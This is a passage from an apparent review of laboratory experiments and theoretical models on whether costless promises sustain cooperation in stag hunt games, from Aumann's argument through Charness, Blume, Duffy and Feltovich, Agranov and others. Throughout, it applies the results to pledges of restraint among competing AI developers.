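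### The other experimenters' payoffs

Charness then ran the Cooper game and the Manchester Aumann game in Barcelona, with 24 students in each and the same one-way written messages. In the Cooper game, 72% of pairs reached an efficient outcome, close to the 65% in the first half of the original sessions.

When pairs played the Manchester game elsewhere, 84% reached the efficient outcome, compared with 18.5% in Manchester. All 120 messages were promises to cooperate, so a promise gave no information about its sender, as Aumann had argued. Yet 107 of the 120 senders kept their promises.

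The main sessions in which senders wrote first show a similar pattern. Of the 30 senders who played safe in those sessions, 19 had promised to cooperate, so promises were a poor way to screen out unreliable senders. Trust survived because there were so few of them. Overall, 91% of senders cooperated, as did 94% of those who promised. Without communication, only 35% of choices were cooperative. Most of the effect of talk must therefore have come from changing what people decided to do, and very little from revealing what they had already decided. This fits Farrell's distinction and the collapse in some of the groups where senders acted first and had no decision left to change.

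The Barcelona results give some support to the view that the Cooper game never tested Aumann's argument. In that game, a sender who planned to play safe had nothing to gain by lying, and 20 of the 23 senders who played safe had announced that they would.

### Whether it paid to believe a promise

The next table compares the threshold belief with the rate at which senders kept their promises, for each experiment where that rate is available. The last column shows the average gain from cooperating after a promise instead of playing safe, as a percentage of what each player gets when both cooperate. For Manchester, where both players spoke, the rates cover pairs in which both promised.

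| Experiment | Threshold belief | Promises kept | Gain from trusting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester, Cooper game | 80% | 96% | +16% |
| Manchester, Aumann game | 87.5% | 50% | −30% |
| Manchester, lying hurts the liar | 75% | 84% | +11% |
| Barcelona, lone cooperator gets 50 | 67% | 96% | +10% |
| Barcelona, lone cooperator gets 10 | 86% | 96% | +8% |
| Barcelona, lone cooperator gets 0 | 87.5% | 89% | +1% |
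| Barcelona, Manchester's Aumann game | 87.5% | 89% | +1% |
| Barcelona, Cooper game | 80% | 97% | +17% |
| Barcelona, sender acts first | 86% | 57% | −22% |
| Barcelona, prisoner's dilemma | None | 10% | −63% |

Receivers gained very little by trusting senders in the Barcelona experiment with Aumann's exact payoffs, although it is celebrated as a success for talk. Senders kept 79 of 89 promises. Trusting them earned receivers an average of 79.9 pesetas a round, and playing safe would have earned 78.9, a difference of less than one US cent. If senders had broken two more promises, playing safe would have been the better policy. Even if the 89 promises are treated as independent, a 95% confidence interval for the share kept runs from roughly 80% to 94%, and the break-even share is well inside it.

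Charness writes that cooperating was the receiver's most profitable response in every group of six. That can't be quite right with Aumann's payoffs. Three groups played this game, each group's senders made at most 30 promises, and senders broke ten in all. Senders in at least one group must have broken four or more, so they kept at most 87% of their promises, just under the threshold.

Receivers cooperated after 85 of the 89 promises, slightly more often than senders kept them. A sender who expected that much trust would get about 86 pesetas by keeping the promise and 80 by breaking it, so the ten senders who broke theirs gave up money on average. The high trust in Barcelona therefore sustained promises, which low trust had undermined in Manchester.

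### Why Manchester and Barcelona differed

The same Aumann game produced efficient outcomes in 84% of pairs in one city and 18.5% in the other, so the payoffs cannot explain the difference. The experiments differed in several ways, each of which may be part of the explanation.

The Manchester experiment used two-way messages and the Barcelona experiment used one-way messages. Charness suggests that players may find it harder to interpret two simultaneous promises in an Aumann game, which would make each promise less credible. Half the promises in Manchester failed even when both players had promised the same thing, so conflicting promises were not the problem. Two-way messages also did better than one-way messages in the original Cooper game. For Charness's explanation to work, a second speaker would have to help in the Cooper game, where liars gain nothing, and do harm in an Aumann game,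 where they gain a little. That is possible, but neither experiment used both kinds of message in an Aumann game, so neither tested it.

The medium also differed, and people may be more reluctant to break a promise they marked by hand than one they typed. Charness acknowledges this but points out that the slips did not prevent lying in the prisoner's dilemma. That control is weaker than it seems, because keeping a promise there cost a sender about 57 pesetas, or 38 cents, on average. In the stag hunt with Aumann's payoffs, a sender who thought the receiver 80% likely to cooperate would give up only 6 pesetas by keeping a promise. A dislike of lying worth 10 pesetas would therefore make a large difference in the stag hunt but almost none in the prisoner's dilemma.

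Clark and colleagues proposed an experiment that would replace the message "I intend to choose" with "I want you to choose". In an Aumann game, the partner learns nothing new from the second message, and the sender cannot break it. If the first message worked better, the difference would show how much people care about keeping their word.

Another possible explanation is that the students differed. Without communication, those in Barcelona cooperated in 29% of choices with Aumann's payoffs, compared with 19% in the Manchester version. Manchester students also announced cooperation only about half the time in the game where lying hurt the liar, which Charness takes as a sign that they expected less of one another. In the 1998 version of the paper, Charness admitted that an appeal to different subject pools is "suspiciously convenient". It also doesn't account for the Cooper game, where the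 same Manchester population kept 96% of mutual promises and so did not distrust promises in general.

Group size may also have mattered. Each Barcelona student had only five possible partners over ten rounds and met each about twice, while each Manchester student met ten different people once. A habit of keeping or breaking promises could form more quickly among six people than among twenty. The Barcelona groups that played in silence or acted first did diverge, some towards cooperation and others towards playing safe.

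Before the Barcelona results appeared, Crawford read the Manchester experiment as support for the idea that talk reassures people, but warned that the logic behind it is "delicate". The Barcelona results make that logic look more robust when one person speaks and then decides, but still fragile when the decision comes first. Too many things differed between the two cities' experiments to tell which was responsible for the different results. To find out, Charness suggested running the same messages in the same form with students from different places.

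## 2000 to 2025: experiments with larger groups, past conduct and private information

The experiments of the 1990s paired anonymous strangers who both knew the payoffs and stood to gain equally from cooperating. But there are more than two AI developers, they have track records, and each knows things about its own prospects that its rivals don't. From 2000 onwards, economists varied conditions like these in the laboratory, usually one or two at a time.

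### Nine players instead of two

When a group has to cooperate, the result may depend on every member or only on most of them. In *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, Blume and Ortmann (2007) tested messages in a game of each type, with 252 subjects in groups of nine.

Each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7. In the minimum game, a player earns 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number anyone in the group picks, minus 10 cents times the player's own number. Everyone earns $1.30 if all nine pick 7, and 70 cents if all nine pick 1. A player who picks 7 while somebody else picks 1 earns only 10 cents. In the median game, payoffs depend on the group's middle choice instead, so one low choice need not hurt the others. Both games are stag hunts with seven stable outcomes instead of two, since it is a Nash equilibrium for all nine players to pick the same number, whichever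 number it is.

A race that one reckless developer can spoil for everyone resembles the minimum game, in which players need a great deal of trust in one another to choose high numbers. Suppose a player is deciding between 7 and 1 and expects each of the eight others to pick one or the other. Picking 7 is the better bet only if there is at least a 50% chance that all eight pick 7. If they decide independently, the player has to be about 92% sure of each of them, because 0.92⁸ is about 0.5. With a single partner and the same payoffs, 50% would be enough.

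In the groups with messages, every player announced a number before each round, and the screen showed how many players had announced each number. The same nine people played all eight rounds together. After each round they learned the group's minimum or median, but not who had picked which number.

| | Minimum game, silent | Minimum game, messages | Median game, silent | Median game, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
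| Players picking 7 in the first round | about 80% | about 80% | 29% | 54% |
| Groups where most players ended on 7 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Average earnings over eight rounds (maximum $10.40) | $4.44 | $7.60 | $8.76 | $9.75 |

In the minimum game, messages had no effect on the first round but a large effect on later rounds. In three of the four groups without messages, one player started with a 1 and the others soon lowered their choices too. Most groups with messages avoided this decline. Players in groups without messages earned less on average than the $5.60 they would have earned if everyone had picked 1 every time.

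The count of six successful groups out of eight is generous, though, because Blume and Ortmann required only five of the nine players to end on 7. In the minimum game, a single low choice reduces everyone's earnings, so earnings are a better measure of success. Only one group earned the maximum, with all nine players choosing 7 in all eight rounds. The lowest average earnings of any group in the minimum game, $3.90, also came from a group that could communicate.

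Promises have to be more reliable in a large group than in a pair. In the first round of the minimum game, 86% of the players who announced 7 then picked it. Two people who keep their word that often can cooperate profitably in many stag hunts. But if eight other players each keep a promise with probability 86%, the chance that all eight do is only about 30%. In the groups that failed, many players announced 7 and then picked a lower number, while others announced a low number and picked it.

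The groups with messages did better than one would expect from a single encounter, probably because they played repeatedly. Blume and Ortmann note that the full benefit of messages appeared only over several rounds, and suggest that players used them to negotiate. About half of the players changed their announcement at least once. With only four silent groups, the difference between groups with and without messages in the minimum game falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.061), but many earlier experiments had found the same collapse in silent groups.

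### A promise or a track record

A player who distrusts promises might look instead at the other side's past conduct. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2000) compared these two sources of information. Students at the University of Pittsburgh played ten rounds each of a stag hunt, a prisoner's dilemma and chicken, with a new partner every round. In chicken, each player does best by holding firm if the other gives way and giving way if the other holds firm. In some sessions, one player in each pair told the partner what they intended to do. In others, one player saw what the partner had done against someone else in the previous round. Players in the remaining sessions had neither kind of information.

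| | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative choices, no information | 61% | 22% | 54% |
| Cooperative choices, with messages | 84% | 40% | 56% |
| Cooperative choices, with past action visible | 76% | 40% | 63% |
| Message matched the sender's action | 89% | 63% | 54% |
| Past action matched the present one | 80% | 72% | 67% |

Messages predicted behaviour better than past actions did in the stag hunt, but less well in the other two games. Both players cooperated in about 36% of stag hunt pairs without information, 59% when one player could see the other's past action, and 76% with messages.

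A past action is hard to interpret in a stag hunt because a player who chose the safe action may only have distrusted the previous partner. Of the players whose partners saw that they had just played safe, 41% cooperated in the next round, compared with 28% of those who announced that they would play safe. A company's record is similarly ambiguous, since a developer that once raced may have done so because it expected its rivals to race.

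The advantage of messages over visible actions comes with two reservations. The safe action always paid 55 points in this stag hunt, so a sender who planned to play safe gained nothing by lying, as in the Cooper game. Duffy and Feltovich also ran only three stag hunt sessions under each condition, and the differences between messages and visible actions in that game were not statistically significant.

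In the Pittsburgh prisoner's dilemma, where lying paid, senders kept 51% of their promises to cooperate, compared with only 10% in Barcelona. Keeping a promise cost about 20 cents on average in Pittsburgh and 38 cents in Barcelona, which may explain part of the gap. Even in Pittsburgh, a receiver who trusted a promise gave up about 20 points on average.

Companies usually have both a pledge and a record, and the two may conflict. Duffy and Feltovich (2006), in *Words, Deeds, and Lies*, ran the same three games with 240 new students and showed receivers the sender's current message and last action. In half of the sessions, receivers also saw the sender's last message, so they could tell whether the sender had lied to the previous partner.

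Players who saw both a sender's message and the sender's past action did no better on average than players who saw only one of these, and often did worse. They did at least as well when the two agreed, but when the two conflicted, they did about as badly as players who knew nothing about their partners. A pledge from a company that has just done the opposite may therefore be no more informative to its rivals than silence. Senders told the truth more often when the next receiver could check whether they had lied.

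Bracht and Feltovich (2009), in *Whatever you say, your reputation precedes you*, found a sharper contrast between words and deeds in a trust game with 240 British students. An investor can keep 2 points or give them up so that an allocator receives 8. The allocator then either splits the 8 equally or keeps them all. A promise to split is not self-committing, because an allocator who has the points always earns more by keeping them.

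Promises had little effect in this game. Cooperation rose substantially when investors could see a single past decision by the allocator. The improvement disappeared in the last round, when allocators knew no future investor would see what they did, which suggests that the record worked partly because allocators were protecting it. A developer's reputation should likewise restrain it less when it expects the race to be decided soon.

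### Voluntary messages that cost a little

Most of these experiments required players to send a message. Companies can stay silent, and making a public pledge takes some effort and may embarrass them later. If every player waits for someone else to send a message, the benefits of communication might disappear.

*Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages* (Blume, Kriss and Weber, 2016) reports an experiment with 250 people in Pittsburgh, mostly students and university staff. It used the payoffs of the Cooper game, where mutual cooperation pays 1,000 points and the safe action pays 800. Players met randomly chosen partners for 40 rounds, and in most sessions they could send a message or stay silent. The price of a message varied between sessions. At 2,500 points to the dollar, a 10-point message cost less than half a cent.

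| Price of a message | Players who announced cooperation | Cooperative choices | Cooperative choices when neither player spoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages possible | – | 42% | 42% |
| Free | 89% | 87% | Too few cases |
| 10 points | 24% | 83% | 76% |
| 100 points | 11% | 76% | 72% |
| 300 points | 5% | 28% | 23% |

A tiny charge was enough to stop most players from sending messages, but they still cooperated almost as often as when messages were free. Most of the effect of communication on cooperation came from simply having the option to talk. About 80% of players cooperated in the first round when messages cost 10 or 100 points, so they did not have to learn this over time.

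Blume and colleagues attribute the result to what players can infer from a partner's silence. A player who is worried that the partner won't cooperate can pay 100 points for a message and still end up with 900 if both then cooperate, more than the 800 from playing safe. A partner who could have bought a message and didn't is probably not worried. If a message costs 300 points, its sender would end up with at most 700, so nobody has reason to buy one and players can infer nothing from silence. At that price, cooperation was as rare as one would expect without messages.

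After mutual silence, players cooperated 72% to 76% of the time, which is below the game's threshold belief of 80%, yet those who cooperated earned more than 800 points on average. This is probably because the averages combine very different groups. In five of the fourteen sessions with a price of 10 or 100 points, players cooperated more than 90% of the time and hardly ever sent a message. In another session, they cooperated only 35% of the time. Most cooperators were in groups where cooperation was the norm, so their partners cooperated more often than the overall average.

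When messages were free, silence seems to have had the opposite meaning. If one player announced cooperation and the other said nothing, fewer than half of these players cooperated. This is weak evidence about how people interpret silence, because nearly all of these cases involved the same three people, one of whom had poor eyesight and trouble clicking the buttons.

Blume and colleagues doubt that unspoken cooperation would survive in groups of more than two. They report that in a separate study of nine-player minimum games, people's reluctance to pay for messages did more harm. They also describe an experiment by Fehr in which players rarely voted to pay for communication before two groups of three merged, and the merged groups then failed to coordinate. A player in a pair can reasonably infer that a silent partner is confident, but in a group of nine that inference has to be right about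 all eight other players.

### When only one player gains

Most experimenters gave both players the same reward for cooperating. Developers may have unequal stakes, since a pause might hurt the leading company and help its rivals. *Communication in stag hunt games* (Agranov, 2024) compared a stag hunt with equal payoffs to one in which the total payoff was the same but only one player gained from moving to mutual cooperation. The 136 participants, recruited online, played 15 rounds with changing partners. The table shows how often both players cooperated in the last five rounds.

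| | No messages | One-way messages | Two-way messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players gain | 20% | 90% | 51% |
| Only one player gains | 2% | 27% | 28% |

Unequal payoffs reduced cooperation mainly by making senders less likely to announce it. With one-way messages and equal payoffs, 92% of senders announced cooperation. With unequal payoffs, 48% did so when the sender had nothing to gain, and only 38% when the sender would profit, perhaps because those senders expected a refusal. Once a message was sent, both players usually did what it proposed, in at least 98% of cases with equal payoffs and 80% with unequal ones.

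With equal payoffs, pairs did much better with one speaker than with two, which reverses the ranking in the original Cooper game. Agranov found that players given two-way messages cooperated only when both had announced cooperation, and both announced it in only 62% of pairs. A second speaker can reassure the first, but can also prevent cooperation by announcing the safe action. Which effect is stronger seems to depend on how readily people announce cooperation, which varies between groups of subjects. Each condition had about 20 participants, so one unusual group could also account for much of the difference.

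### When only one player knows which game it is

In the experiments described so far, all players knew the payoffs, but a developer may privately know that a technical advance has made racing much more profitable. In McDaniel's experiment, 150 students in pairs decided whether to enter a market. Staying out was the cooperative choice. Each player earned 4 points if both stayed out and 2 if both entered, and a player who stayed out alone earned nothing. Entering alone paid 6 points in a prisoner's dilemma and less in a stag hunt, and chance determined which of these games a pair played. One player knew which game it was, while the other knew only which was more likely, with a probability of 70%. In half of the sessions, the informed player could announce a choice first.

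McDaniel used two versions of the stag hunt. In the riskier version, entering alone paid 3, which made it an Aumann game with a threshold belief of 67%. In the safer version, entering alone paid 1, which removed the motive to mislead and lowered the threshold to 40%. These thresholds apply when both players know they are in the stag hunt.

| Both players stayed out | No messages | Messages |
|---|---|---|
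| Riskier version, stag hunt likely | 42% | 32% |
| Riskier version, prisoner's dilemma likely | 25% | 16% |
| Safer version, stag hunt likely | 35% | 85% |
| Safer version, prisoner's dilemma likely | 6% | 68% |

Messages greatly changed behavior in the safer version but had no effect in the riskier one. This is what we would expect from Aumann's argument, but the versions differed in risk as well as in the motive to lie, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of that motive, as McDaniel acknowledges.

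A simpler explanation is that the uninformed player in the riskier version had very little to gain from trust. Suppose the stag hunt is 70% likely and the informed player behaves as well as one could reasonably hope, staying out in a stag hunt and entering in a prisoner's dilemma. The uninformed player then expects 2.8 points from staying out and 2.7 from entering, a difference of only 0.1 points even with complete trust. In the safer version, the same calculation gives 2.8 and 1.3, a difference of 1.5 points. A message that removed nearly all doubt about the informed player's good intentions could still fail in the riskier version, because the uninformed player still wouldn't know which game was being played.

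The high rate of cooperation in the safer version is also surprising because informed players often stayed out even when they knew they were in a prisoner's dilemma and would have earned more in that round by entering. In 87% of these rounds they announced that they would stay out, and in 67% they actually stayed out. They had a reason to protect their partner's trust, since each pair stayed together for 16 rounds and the uninformed player learned after every round which game it had been.

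Such lasting partnerships raise cooperation even without messages. In a study by Clark and Sefton that McDaniel cites, 60% of pairs who knew they would stay together reached the efficient outcome in their first round, compared with 30% of pairs who met only once. McDaniel's figures therefore probably overstate the effect of talk between strangers. They may apply better to companies that watch one another for years.

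Informed players failed to exploit the others with their messages. In the riskier version, they earned slightly less in the prisoner's dilemma with messages (2.89 points a round) than without (3.10). When their partners thought a prisoner's dilemma was likely, they held back only about a third of the time after an informed player promised to stay out.

### Honesty about private preferences

Messages can also state what the sender wants instead of what the sender will do. Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2025) studied such messages in *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information*, using a battle of the sexes instead of a stag hunt. Each player gets 1 point if both choose the option that player prefers, 0.65 or 0.9 if both choose the one the partner prefers, and nothing if their choices differ. Only that player knows whether their middle payoff is 0.65 or 0.9. The 144 students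 at the University of York played 20 rounds, with one-way messages, two-way messages or none, and the messages could state only this private value.

A lone speaker whose second choice is worth 0.9 can get the preferred outcome by claiming it is worth only 0.65, and so appearing to have more to lose. Yet 79% of these speakers told the truth, compared with 82% of speakers whom a lie could only hurt. Since the two groups lied at similar rates, many of the false reports were probably due to confusion or generosity rather than an attempt to gain. However, lying could gain a speaker only 0.1 points, or 10 pence, a round.

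In *Common-Value Public Goods and Informational Social Dilemmas*, Cox and Stoddard (2018) studied another kind of game, in which people contribute to a common fund. Players lied more, and talk helped less, when they had more to gain from exaggerating their private information.

In the York experiment, players earned more with one speaker than with two, and least with none. Two honest speakers often had no way to settle their disagreement, because if both reported the same value, they had no reason to favour either choice. Of the pairs that reported the same value, 48% made different choices and earned nothing. A single honest speaker avoided this problem because both players could let that one report decide. Developers that agree on restraint but disagree about its terms, such as which safeguards to keep, face a similar conflict, and simultaneous pledges could commit them to different terms.

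### Conversation instead of fixed phrases

Nearly all of these players could send only a number or one of two prepared sentences. People who can speak freely can explain their reasoning, ask for a promise and answer doubts. Charness, Feri and colleagues let players who were linked in a network chat freely before a game. The game was harder than a stag hunt because the best joint outcome was not an equilibrium. Free chat was very effective at producing that outcome, while restricted messages had little effect. Restricted messages did work well in a network stag hunt. Free conversation therefore seems to matter most when a promise alone gives the listener too little reason to believe it.

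Experiments with prisoner's dilemmas point the same way. Bracht and Feltovich summarise a 1995 meta-analysis of such experiments by Sally, which found that players cooperated more when they could talk aloud and when the experimenter asked them for promises, but found no such relationship for written messages. The result for written messages is a reason for caution about published pledges, though the prisoner's dilemma is a different game from the stag hunt. For the stag hunt, *Communication increases cooperation among students in a coordination game* (2025) gives more recent evidence that communication in general increases cooperation. It stresses the value of communication when players have to discover relevant information together, and leaves the effects of content and timing to later research.

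### Which conditions strengthen or weaken talk

Talk had its largest effects where both players gained from cooperating and lacked only confidence in each other. In Agranov's experiment, one-way messages raised joint cooperation by 70 percentage points when both players gained from it, but by only 25 when only one did. Playing repeatedly with the same people also appears to help, since they can use later rounds to repair a failure or punish a broken promise. A pledge has more effect when it matches a player's past conduct, and can have none when it conflicts with that conduct. Free conversation seems to help in games where short messages fail.

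Talk is less effective in larger groups if everyone's cooperation is necessary, because each added member makes it less likely that everyone will keep their promise, even when each promise is fairly reliable. Private information makes talk less effective when even a listener who fully trusts the speaker would gain little by cooperating. The number of speakers has no consistent effect. Two speakers did better than one in the Cooper game but worse in Agranov's and in the York experiment, where their announcements could conflict.

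The effect of a motive to lie is still uncertain. Of these experiments, McDaniel's riskier game is the clearest example of a stag hunt in which a player can gain from a false promise. Messages failed in that game, but the listener also faced more risk and had less to gain, which could also explain the failure. None of the experiments combined a large group, unequal gains and private information, as a pledge among several AI developers might.

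## 1998 to 2020: theories of why costless messages sometimes work

According to Aumann's argument, a promise in an Aumann game gives the listener no information. The students in Manchester behaved much as this implies, while most of those in Barcelona kept their promises and trusted each other's. Economists have proposed four kinds of explanation for why talk sometimes works, each replacing one of Aumann's assumptions. Lying may itself leave the speaker worse off, people may reason only a few steps ahead, listeners may take words at their ordinary meaning, and players may not know what the other side wants.

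### When lying costs something

Suppose a developer that pledges restraint and then races loses c points, through guilt, embarrassment or lost goodwill. A racing developer gets 7 points plus the probability that its rival restrains, so a false pledge helps it only by raising that probability. If the rival would restrain with probability 10% after silence and 70% after a pledge, the pledge gains the developer 0.6 points. A developer that plans to race will not pledge if c is larger than this gain, which can never exceed 1 point. If c is above 1 for every developer, only those that intend to restrain will pledge.

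A lying cost below 1 point deters lying less reliably, because a liar gains more when rivals are trusting. At c = 0.5, a would-be racer won't lie to a rival that mostly ignores pledges but will lie to one that mostly believes them. Lying costs also differ from person to person. A rival that starts out 60% confident can act on a pledge only if at most 21% of would-be racers make it. If rivals fully believed pledges and would-be racers' lying costs were spread evenly between zero and some maximum, that maximum would have to be at least about 4.7 points to meet this limit.

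The Barcelona students do not seem to have minded lying much. When senders chose their action before writing their message, two thirds of those who had chosen the safe action lied about it, even though they could gain at most one point in Aumann's game, worth about 7 cents.

Lying costs can also change what a developer does after it pledges. Restraint is still worth 9p, but racing is now worth 7 + p − c, so the threshold belief falls from 7/8 to (7 − c)/8. The threshold is 75% when c = 1 and 50% when c = 3. A sender who has yet to act can avoid the cost by keeping the promise, but one who has already played safe no longer can. This could explain why Barcelona's students cooperated so much more when they wrote their messages before acting.

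However, mutual racing remains an equilibrium unless c is above 7, because even a developer that has pledged does better to race if it is certain its rival will. Lying costs therefore make trust easier to sustain but do not create it. With lying costs, two speakers should also do better than one, because each pledge lowers the threshold of the player who makes it. Two speakers did better in the original Cooper game but not in Agranov's experiment.

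Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, cite a 2008 experiment by Vanberg in which people seemed to value keeping their word for its own sake, but their own results support this explanation less. They had each subject play two communication games and also make a private report to the experimenter, where a lie could not mislead another player. Honesty in the private report was a poor predictor of honesty in the games. In the game about private information, most senders who told the truth were doing what paid best given what they believed about their opponents. Neither game was a stag hunt, so the results may not apply to stag hunts, but they are a reason to consider people's beliefs about each other as well as their conscience.

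Charging honest and dishonest senders alike for a message can also make a pledge informative. If pledging costs 1.5 points, a developer that pledges and then races gets at most 6.5, less than the 7 it could have got by racing without pledging. One that pledges and restrains can end up with 7.5. Any cost between 1 and 2 points has this effect. The economist Sjaak Hurkens showed in 1996 that even tiny message costs can help when both players can pay them. In games where the players like the same outcome best, a demanding test of stability selects that outcome. This fits the Pittsburgh experiment, in which players cooperated almost as often when messages cost a little as when they were free.

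### Players who think only a few steps ahead

In Aumann's argument, the rival works out why the developer pledged, and the developer knows the rival will do so. Ellingsen and Östling instead use the level-k model, in which people reason for a limited number of steps. A level-0 player chooses an action at random and announces it truthfully. A level-1 player believes its opponent is level-0 and does whatever is best against it, though there may be no actual level-0 players. A level-2 player does whatever is best against a level-1 player, and so on.

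With Aumann's payoffs and one speaker, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. A level-1 sender expects the receiver to choose at random. Racing is worth 7.5 and restraint 4.5, so the sender races, and honestly announces it.
2. A level-1 receiver assumes that announcements are honest, and so restrains after a pledge and races after an announcement of racing.
3. A level-2 sender expects to be believed. Pledging and then restraining yields 9, while pledging and then racing yields 8, so the sender pledges and keeps the promise.
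4. A level-2 receiver expects a level-1 sender, who would announce racing. If a pledge arrives instead, the receiver takes it to come from an honest level-0 sender and restrains.

Players at higher levels behave like those at level 2. Without messages, everyone from level 1 upwards races.

The model departs from Aumann at the third step. A developer sure it will be believed has no reason to race, and so no use for a false pledge. The model also depends on a slight preference for honesty, which determines what players say when their messages don't affect their payoffs. Ellingsen and Östling acknowledge that without this preference, messages would have no effect.

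Ellingsen and Östling illustrate the value of reassurance with a game in which one player can take a safe 10 points or try for 11, but gets nothing from trying if the partner makes a choice that is always bad for the partner. Under standard theory, the player should try for 11 even without a message, since a rational partner would never make that choice. Ellingsen and Östling expect many people to take the 10 unless the partner first says something reassuring, because they are not quite sure that the partner is rational.

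Two-way messages add reassurance but can also add confusion. A level-1 player who hears an announcement copies it. Because this player can't predict what the other will announce, they pick their own message at random. The table shows what happens when players of each level meet.

| | One-way messages | Two-way messages |
|---|---|---|
| Level-1 sender, level-1 receiver | Both race | All four outcomes equally likely |
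| Level-1 sender, level-2 receiver | Both race | Both restrain |
| Level-2 sender, level-1 receiver | Both restrain | Both restrain |
| Level-2 sender, level-2 receiver | Both restrain | Both restrain |

(With two-way messages both players send and receive, so the two middle rows describe the same pair.)

If a share p₁ of players is at level 1 and the rest are at higher levels, the average payoff is 9 − 2p₁ with one-way messages and 9 − 3p₁² with two-way messages. Two-way messages therefore yield more when fewer than two thirds of players are at level 1. They yield 8.25 against 8 for one-way messages when half the players are at level 1, but 7.08 against 7.4 when 80% are.

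The model fits the original Cooper experiment fairly well. The 53% success rate with one-way messages implies that 47% of players were at level 1. With that share, the model predicts that 83% of pairs will cooperate when both players send messages, and about 90% did. The model fits much worse with a 2005 stag hunt experiment by Burton, Loomes and Sefton, which Ellingsen and Östling report. In that experiment, 52% of pairs reached the efficient outcome when one player sent a message, but only 34% did when both sent one.

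The Manchester results are even harder to reconcile with the model. Its predictions are the same for the Cooper game and the Aumann game, because players at every level have the same best choices in both. If both players promise to cooperate, both should do so in either game. In Manchester's Aumann game, both players kept their promises in only a quarter of such pairs.

Ellingsen and Östling also consider the cognitive hierarchy model, where a player expects a mixture of all the lower levels and deception becomes possible. Suppose a sender thinks that some receivers choose at random regardless of the message and that the rest believe pledges. If more than a quarter choose at random, the chance that a pledge brings restraint is below 7/8, so the sender pledges restraint but races, as Aumann expected. With two speakers, a player who has both sent and received a pledge can expect restraint from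 a partner who chooses at random but reports the choice honestly, as well as from one who believes pledges. The model therefore predicts deception with one speaker, the design that succeeded in Barcelona, but not with two, the design that failed in Manchester.

Both models describe people playing a game for the first time, but the experiments lasted ten rounds or more, so Ellingsen and Östling regard most of the evidence as an imperfect test. Players who see a few promises broken in early rounds could learn to distrust later ones.

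Andreas Blume also found, in a 1998 theoretical model, that two speakers can do better than one in a stag hunt. He studied populations whose behaviour evolves over time and assumed that messages start out with a little meaning. For example, players who are otherwise indifferent might lean towards cooperating when both have announced it. Ellingsen and Östling describe this as slight gullibility in the listener, whereas their own result relies on honesty in imagined level-0 speakers.

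For larger groups, they consider the minimum game, in which the lowest choice determines what everyone can earn. If all players are at level 2 or above and all of them speak, the group reaches the best outcome. If even one player cannot speak, the argument fails because a level-1 player can no longer predict the lowest choice.

### When words keep their ordinary meaning

Lo keeps the assumption that players are rational but restricts how a listener can respond to a message. The listener may ignore it or follow its plain meaning, but may not do the opposite of what it recommends. Lo then repeatedly removes every strategy that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

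In the game with Aumann's payoffs, the sender always wants the rival to restrain. Announcing a plan to race can therefore only hurt the sender, so Lo's procedure removes that message. Every sender then pledges restraint, but the procedure stops there, and the sender and listener may each still restrain or race. Lo proves that talk rules out nothing that was reasonable without it in any game where statements are self-committing and the sender has the same preference about the listener's action whatever the sender plans to do.

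The result changes if racing alone yields 6 instead of 8, which makes a pledge self-signalling. Pledging restraint and then racing can now only hurt a developer. Once the procedure removes that strategy, the rival knows a pledge is honest and does best to believe it. The developer then pledges, restrains and gets 9. Lo proves more generally that if a game is both self-committing and self-signalling, the sender is guaranteed the best payoff it could get by openly committing to an action before the listener responds.

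This supports Aumann's claim that only self-signalling statements guarantee coordination. It is also compatible with almost anything students did in an Aumann game. The theorem does not apply to the Cooper game, because it requires a player's payoff to change whenever the other player's action changes.

Schlag and Vida (2015), in *Believing when Credible*, reach a sharper conclusion about Aumann's game. They assume that a listener believes the speaker whenever belief is possible, and they judge a set of possible messages as a whole. In the simplest case, the messages are "I will restrain" and "I will race". This set is credible if, in some equilibrium, the speaker would follow through on whichever message it sent and the listener would believe it. Otherwise, the listener ignores both messages.

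When the developer speaks before acting, the set is credible. If the rival believes the developer will race, both race and get 7, and if it believes the developer will restrain, both restrain and get 9. The developer would not gain in either case by departing from its announcement. It therefore announces restraint, and mutual restraint is the only outcome left.

When the developer has already made a hidden choice, the set is not credible. A developer that has raced gets 8 if its rival restrains and 7 if its rival races, so it would lie and say it had restrained. The rival therefore ignores whatever it hears, and all three Nash equilibria remain possible, including the one in which players choose at random. If the lone racer gets 7 instead of 8, a developer that has raced gains nothing by hiding it, so talk leads to mutual restraint whether the developer talks before or after choosing. In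 the prisoner's dilemma, both players defect in either order.

Schlag and Vida thus make Farrell's distinction between speaking first and acting first exact, by assuming the trust that Aumann questioned. They get one outcome where Lo gets four because, unlike Lo, they do not let a listener doubt a pledge that might be honest. In their 2020 revision, they write that a willingness to believe seems most natural among people who know each other, unlike the anonymous students in the experiments. They also show that the developer may not need to say anything informative, because knowing that it could have made a credible pledge can be enough for the rival to restrain itself.

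Their result does not extend to every game where the players want the same thing. They construct a counterexample with three actions per player, in which every equilibrium has the speaker using the same action at least some of the time. The speaker then cannot credibly say that he or she will avoid that action, so talk about intentions no longer rules out the worse equilibria.

### When each side is unsure what the other wants

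In the models discussed so far, both players know the payoffs. Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, give one player private information. In their main example, two firms each receive 100 if both invest and nothing from their own investment otherwise. Investing costs the first firm 90. It costs the second firm 90 with probability 80% and 110 with probability 20%, and only the second firm knows which.

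A firm with a cost of 110 never invests. The uninformed firm can expect at best 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10 from investing, so without messages neither firm invests. Whether messages help depends on a small side effect that one firm's investment has on the other. If it costs the other firm 1, a high-cost firm would rather its partner did not invest, so it admits its high cost. A low-cost firm is then believed when it says its cost is low, and both invest. If the other firm gains 1 instead, a high-cost firm also wants its partner to invest and will claim to have a low cost. Neither firm then invests in any equilibrium, even though the gain makes joint investment more attractive to both.

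Baliga and Morris prove a general version of this. If the listener has only two actions, and every type of informed speaker wants the listener to take the same one whatever the speaker plans to do, messages have no effect in any equilibrium, because every speaker would send whichever message made that action most likely.

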